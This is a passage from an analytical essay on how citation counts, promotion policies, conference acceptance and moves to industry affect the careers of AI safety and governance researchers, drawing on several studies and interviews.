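Policy citation counts can also mislead in a small field, because researchers at one think tank often cite friends at another, and Overton records this as policy uptake. The Center for a New American Security helped produce *Malicious Use*, so a citation in one of its later reports would be little evidence that any government had listened.

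The objection weakens the case for policy counts more than the case for considering policy influence. Britain's national research assessment asks universities for written case studies of the effects of their research, with evidence such as official testimony, and expert panels grade them. A panel can ask whether a committee quoted the researcher or whether a draft changed after a meeting. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) compared the Overton database with grades from the 2014 assessment and concluded that it holds enough citations to support analysis in some areas, naming health, economics, social care and the environment. Adie founded Overton and had no reason to understate what it can do, yet the list includes neither law nor technology policy.

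### Topic, discipline or format

Governance researchers can have low citation counts because of their topic, their discipline or the form in which they publish. The evidence is weakest for topic. In most disciplines, writing about AI seems to have raised citation counts in 2023 and 2024. Companies also compete less in governance than in alignment, since they publish little on policy questions such as audits and copyright.

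Governance researchers have lower raw citation counts than machine-learning researchers mostly because of their discipline. Lawyers and political scientists, like philosophers, would have low counts whatever they wrote about. For example, "Governance of artificial intelligence" was the most cited article from the journal *Policy and Society* in a June 2026 copy of CitEc, an index of citations in economics and related subjects. It had 38 citations, which would look ordinary for a machine-learning paper, though CitEc covers only part of the literature.

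Publishing work as a report or preprint seems to affect whether databases count its citations more than whether anyone cites it. If the count of 778 is even roughly right, many researchers cited *Malicious Use* although no journal had published it. Researchers can still get less credit for reports and preprints in Scopus, Web of Science and Overton. *Malicious Use* also has at least two identifiers, one as a preprint and one from Cambridge's repository, so it may lose citations the way TruthfulQA does. This matters little to senior researchers, but a doctoral student in political science who spends a year on a think-tank report will have one fewer journal article to show a hiring committee, however widely officials read the report.

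## What citation counts do in academic hiring and promotion

A low citation count harms an academic only if the people who hire and promote consider it. Universities put some of their criteria for candidates in writing, and several teams have counted how often these criteria mention citations. The written criteria are an incomplete guide to decisions, because committees meet in private and can give a criterion great weight or none. Career records show who got which job, but not why.

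### What promotion policies ask for

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti et al., 2025) covers 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Universities and other academic institutions wrote 314 of them, and government agencies wrote the other 218. The team recorded which of 30 criteria each policy mentioned and weighted the results by the number of researchers in each country, so the percentages roughly describe the rules that researchers face.

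| Criterion | Policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
| Teaching | 93% |
| Funding | 79% |
| Mentoring | 75% |
| Patents | 63% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Effects on society | 53% |
| Order of authors | 46% |
| Recent publications | 37% |
| Quality of publications, judged without metrics | 28% |
| Citations | 27% |

Citations appear in 27% of the policies, and funding appears in nearly three times as many. A large grant would therefore help a safety researcher under more of these policies than a high citation count would.

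The 27% may understate how much citations matter, because a committee member can look up a candidate's Google Scholar profile even if the policy doesn't mention citations. Policies covering 11% of candidates warn against misusing such statistics, but most don't address the issue. The figure could also overstate the importance of citations, because Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a criterion appeared, not how much it counted. Most of the policies came with detailed forms and points systems, in which citations might be worth a few points out of a hundred.

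The sample is also not random, because Lim and colleagues gathered the policies through members and alumni of the Global Young Academy, an international organisation of early-career scientists. And the study covers promotion to full professor, which usually comes years after a first academic job and tenure, the decisions that worry young safety researchers most.

In the United States and Canada, the rules at research universities refer to metrics more often than those at other universities. Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019), in *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, analysed 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities. Half of the universities used at least one term such as "citations", "impact factor" or "acceptance rates" in these documents. The share rose to 75% among research-focused universities and 94% among the most research-intensive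 American ones, which include most of the universities with many safety papers.

These percentages are not comparable with the 27%. A journal's acceptance rate counted as a metric, and a university counted if a single department's document mentioned any metric. Some universities supplied only a general handbook, while one supplied 45 documents from its departments and schools and so had many more chances to be counted. The 94% also comes from only about 15 universities.

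Counting departments and schools separately gives a better idea of what a candidate would face. At research-focused universities, 85% of departments and schools in the physical sciences and mathematics, which probably include computer science, mentioned metrics, compared with 66% in the social sciences and humanities. The gap could partly be chance, because these percentages are based on only 21 and 39 units. Lim and colleagues found little difference between disciplines, except that engineering policies put more weight on results such as patents and funding.

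### What the rules say about conference papers and forum posts

Some documents are specific enough to show how a safety researcher could lose credit. The anthropology department at the University of Utah told its committee to check how often others cited a candidate each year in the Social Science Citation Index, and expected candidates to be "visible in the citation indices". Martín-Martín and colleagues found that Web of Science, which includes this index, contained only a third of social science citations. A governance researcher cited mainly in reports would look worse there than in Google Scholar.

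Purdue's anthropology department warned that self-published, poorly refereed or online writing "may be given little or no stature". An institute at Loyola University Chicago counted articles for the general public as professional contributions rather than research. Under rules like these, an influential forum post or policy brief would add little to a candidate's research record even if the committee knew about it.

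In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) searched the same 864 documents for mentions of the journal impact factor. Documents from 23% of the universities mentioned it, and the share was 40% among research-focused universities. Of the 30 universities that mentioned it, 26 supported its use in at least one document, and none banned it.

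The Loyola institute went further and scored articles by multiplying their citations by the journal's impact factor. A NeurIPS paper has no journal impact factor, so the formula could not score it, however often it was cited. The institute works on environmental sustainability, and a computer science department would be unlikely to adopt such a rule, because the field's most prestigious venues are conferences. But safety researchers also apply to law schools, philosophy departments and interdisciplinary institutes, where the rules may be based on the assumption that good work appears in journals.

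These documents vary in age, and the Utah one dates from 2000. Both teams also cautioned that written rules cannot show what committees do. The University of California, San Diego welcomed citation rates and h-indices in its guidelines, but acknowledged that some members of its committee were sceptical of them. Two candidates with the same count could therefore fare differently depending on which members reviewed them.

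### Evidence from computer science careers

Testing whether citation counts affect decisions would require comparing candidates who publish at the same conferences, come from similar universities and have equally good recommendation letters, but differ in citations. This is difficult because letter writers can see the counts too, and may call a candidate's work influential partly because many people cite it.

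A large study of computer scientists gets part of the way by isolating the effect of one accepted paper. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a working paper, used the ICLR conference, which publishes the referees' ratings for both accepted and rejected submissions. Their method had three steps:

1. They took about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and matched them to their education and job histories.
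2. They gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in their referees' ratings, demographics and earlier jobs.
3. They compared how the two groups' careers changed after the decision.

If the accepted and rejected groups were otherwise alike, any later difference in their careers came from the acceptance. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Most papers have few citations a year after a conference accepts them, so the early effect probably comes from the conference's name rather than from citations.

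Acceptance made female students significantly more likely to get a tenure-track job, which leads to a decision on a permanent post, but no more likely to work at the six companies. It made male students more likely to join the companies but did not increase their chances of getting a tenure-track job.

These results suggest that employers consider where someone publishes before the papers have had time to gather citations. That helps safety researchers whose papers reach the main conferences, as a growing number do. It helps agent foundations researchers much less, because their papers rarely appear at those conferences. Miserocchi and colleagues divide papers only into AI and other computer science, so we can't tell from their results whether an accepted paper on deceptive AI helps a researcher as much as one on computer vision.

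They also followed about 150,000 people who had published at 89 computer science conferences. Each additional AI paper before graduation raised the chance of a job at one of the six companies by half a percentage point, about 7% of the average chance. AI papers predicted academic jobs less well than papers in other areas of computer science did. Companies may hire many of the AI authors first, or people who want company jobs may choose to work on AI. These explanations are likelier than a university prejudice against AI.

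None of these results measures how much a higher citation count helps a candidate once a committee knows their conference publications, university and recommendation letters. None of them compares the hiring or tenure of safety researchers with that of other academics.

### Reputation and demand

David Krueger recalls that academics long regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra similarly told Transformer that academics had felt the kind of suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She describes safety now as a "super, super hot topic".

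The obvious explanation is that attitudes changed, and the growth in conference papers since 2020 supports it. But Krueger and Saphra may also have different work in mind. Krueger was talking about alignment and the people who worry about existential risk. Saphra studies interpretability, which is the largest safety topic at the main conferences and appeals to people with no interest in existential risk. A department could be eager to hire interpretability researchers and still find it odd that a candidate works on corrigibility.

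Neither of them mentioned citations. They described a bad reputation, as did the doctoral students who told Hobbhahn that others found safety "not serious". A bad reputation can also lower citation counts, because researchers avoid citing work they think is cranky. A committee that rejected an alignment researcher in 2016 might have seen a low count, but the same suspicion could have caused both the count and the rejection. If so, the low count didn't cause the rejection, and better databases would not have helped.

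The success of robustness research is weak evidence for this reading. Researchers mostly presented that work as security or machine learning, so they had no fringe reputation to overcome, but it also had far more potential readers than alignment theory.

An experiment could separate the effect of a topic's reputation from the effect of citation counts. Researchers could ask experienced committee members to rate pairs of invented applications that differed only in topic, such as deceptive AI and image recognition, or only in citation count. If ratings were lower for the safety topic but did not change with the count, the problem would be reputation. Ratings of invented applicants are an imperfect guide to real decisions, but this method would avoid the problem that researchers choose their own topics, so those in different fields may differ in ability.

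Demand from students now gives departments a reason to hire in safety. "Academia is not hurting for students", Saphra told Transformer. Applications to MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, grew roughly twentyfold in three years. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had drawn some language-processing academics into interpretability. A committee that needs someone to supervise these students may care more about a candidate's research topic than their citation count.

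Saphra is due to become a professor at Boston University, after working at a Harvard research institute. Krueger had a tenure-track job at Cambridge by 2021, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was about to join MIT that year, when alignment was still largely seen as fringe. So departments were hiring people who worked openly on alignment even then. But all three of these researchers succeeded, and people who applied and failed rarely give interviews about it.

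Funding may matter more than citations. About 79% of the policies in the study by Lim and colleagues mention funding, and according to Transformer, American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Most organisations in the field therefore turn to private donors. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities.

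A safety academic with a private donor's grant could do well under a policy that requires funding from any source. The same academic could struggle in a department that expects government grants, since private donors often pay less towards a university's running costs. That disadvantage would come from the source of the funding, not from citation counts.

### Who is most exposed

The effect of low citations depends on when someone is judged. Suppose a researcher publishes one paper a year from the start of a five-year doctorate and comes up for tenure six years after finishing it. Suppose also that each paper gains the same number of citations every year. The table gives total citations and h-indices for several invented citation rates.

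| Citations per paper each year | Total after the doctorate | h-index after the doctorate | Total at the tenure review | h-index at the tenure review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 55 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 330 | 9 |
| 12 | 120 | 4 | 660 | 10 |
| 6 for papers from the doctorate, 1 for later ones | 60 | 4 | 255 | 5 |

Doctoral students have so few citations that the counts don't distinguish them well. The researcher with 12 citations a year per paper has the same h-index after the doctorate as the one with 6, and a single successful paper could outweigh the difference in their totals. Sensible committees will therefore rely on venues, letters and the papers themselves, although a student with 10 citations in total could still be eliminated if someone sorts the applications by citations.

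New faculty are more exposed to differences in citations, because those differences have had time to grow by the tenure review. Even then, the h-index falls sharply only when a researcher's audience is very small. Halving the rate from 12 citations a year to 6 lowers the index by one point, while a further fall to one a year cuts it roughly in half. A safety researcher who is cited somewhat less than colleagues may therefore look fine by h-index and poor by total citations. Delayed recognition adds to the disadvantage for unusual work, since the slow first years take up much of the time before the review.

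*People who switch topics* could be at a disadvantage that their total citation count doesn't show. The last row of the table describes someone who finishes a doctorate on a popular subject and then moves to one with few readers. Their earlier papers keep collecting citations, so their total is only 23% lower than if they had stayed. But their h-index is 5 instead of 9, the same as if they had worked on the unpopular subject all along. A committee that asks for recent work, as 37% of the policies do, would look mostly at six papers with 15 citations between them.

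Switching fields can also make it harder to get letters for a tenure case. These usually come from established people in the candidate's field, and someone who switched three years ago may not know many of them. This helps explain why the doctoral students and academics whom Hobbhahn met preferred to describe their existing topic as safety rather than switch.

*Middle authors on large teams* face the opposite problem, because they may have many citations but get little credit for them. More policies mention the order of authors (46%) than mention citations, and 26% mention what each author did. A student who was the ninth of 20 authors on a famous paper has all of its citations on Google Scholar, but a careful committee will ask what the student contributed. Unless someone writes a letter explaining this, the paper may count for less than a modest one with the student's name first. Alphabetical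 author lists, like the one on the MIT robustness paper, mislead committees that don't know the custom.

Tenured professors risk the least by moving into an unpopular part of safety, because they can lose grants, students and esteem, but not usually their jobs. Their students risk more, because they will apply for jobs with papers on a topic that their adviser chose with the security of tenure.

### Highly cited researchers leave for companies

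High citation counts may help AI researchers' careers more outside universities than inside them. Using OpenAlex data, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move from universities to industry.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in the *Nature* article *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, describe a study whose model drew on nearly seven million papers. In that study, a highly cited researcher roughly five years into a career was 100 times as likely to leave for industry in the next year as someone with ten years' experience and average citations.

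The ratio compares two groups that differ in age as well as citations. To use invented figures, if early-career researchers were ten times as likely to move as veterans, and highly cited researchers ten times as likely as average ones, the two effects would multiply to 100. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people leave. If an average veteran had a 0.1% chance of moving in a given year, a highly cited early-career researcher would have a 10% chance and would still probably stay.

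An earlier study by Jurowetzki and others, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), supports the same conclusion. It covered 60,701 AI researchers, of whom about 8% had moved from academia to industry. Those who moved had more publications and higher average citations than those who stayed in universities or those who had only worked in industry.

Pay is one of several reasons researchers move from universities to industry. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked publication records to American employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. After adjusting for inflation, the earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million by the end of the period, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. People who moved to industry earned 63% more afterwards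 than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

Access to models is another reason to leave academia. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, but the belief alone could make a doctoral student leave. A safety researcher may also think their work will do the most good at a company.

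Industry jobs also make some researchers less dependent on a university's decision. Someone who works on training methods, interpretability or jailbreaks can leave for industry if a committee turns them down, and a department that fears losing them has a reason to overlook a modest citation count. Someone who works on the theory of idealised agents has fewer outside offers, so the people with the fewest citations may also have the weakest bargaining position.

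Moving to industry can make it harder to return to academia, because researchers who move tend to publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. In the study that the Becker Friedman Institute summarised, people who left academia permanently published 65% fewer papers a year. The two studies use different data and comparison groups, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

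Studies disagree about how moving to industry affects the impact of researchers' work. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to large companies produced more highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science.

Safety researchers may find it particularly hard to publish from inside a company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. A paper about a product's dangers is more likely to have such implications than one about a faster way to train it. Someone who spent five years studying such dangers at a company might have few papers to show a university afterwards, whatever they had achieved.

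### Why the researchers who remain are not a fair sample

When highly cited researchers leave universities, the average citation count of those who stay falls, even if nobody's work is cited less. Suppose 100 people finish doctorates in a safety topic that companies want. Twenty have 500 citations each and 80 have 50 each, so the average is 140. Companies then hire 15 of the highly cited group and 20 of the others. The 65 who remain in universities average 85 citations, about 40% below the original 140.

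Now suppose another topic starts with the same 100 records, but companies have no interest in it and everyone stays, so its average is still 140. Someone comparing the two groups of academics would conclude that the safety topic earns fewer citations, when the difference came entirely from hiring. The median would be 50 in both groups, so comparing medians would not mislead in this example.

The bias could just as easily run the other way. If universities turned away the least cited safety researchers and kept the rest, those who remained would have high average citation counts. A survey of current professors would then find no sign of a penalty, because it would leave out the people whose choice of topic had hurt their careers. For the same reason, the cases of Krueger, Saphra and Hadfield-Menell cannot show how common such rejections are.

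ETO's averages suffer less from this problem because they count papers, not people. A paper written at Berkeley normally stays credited to Berkeley after its author joins a company. But ETO cannot count the papers the author would have written at Berkeley had they stayed. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that moves to the large companies deprive the public of about 1,050 AI papers a year. They treat this as a rough figure because people may publish more than usual just before they move, to attract offers.

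Researchers who join a company and stop publishing also disappear from databases of papers, but they still appear in employment records. The 2021 study found 89% of its AI researchers in academia throughout their observable careers, while the study using American employment records found 68% in industry by 2019. Some of the gap exists because the 2021 study was not limited to the United States, and the rest probably comes from this difference in how the studies tracked people.

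The gaps could be larger for safety researchers than for others. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers when Strauss's team assembled its data on generative AI, so a study that used it to follow careers could miss people who left universities for Anthropic, which concentrates on safety. Miserocchi and colleagues counted only moves to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM as moves to top firms. Their count leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could also understate how many safety researchers left.

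A fair test would take everyone who finished a doctorate in machine learning in a given year, group them by research topic, and follow them for ten years, including those who left academia. It would record the jobs they were offered as well as the ones they took, because neither employment records nor citation counts show whether someone working at a company turned down a professorship or was never offered one.
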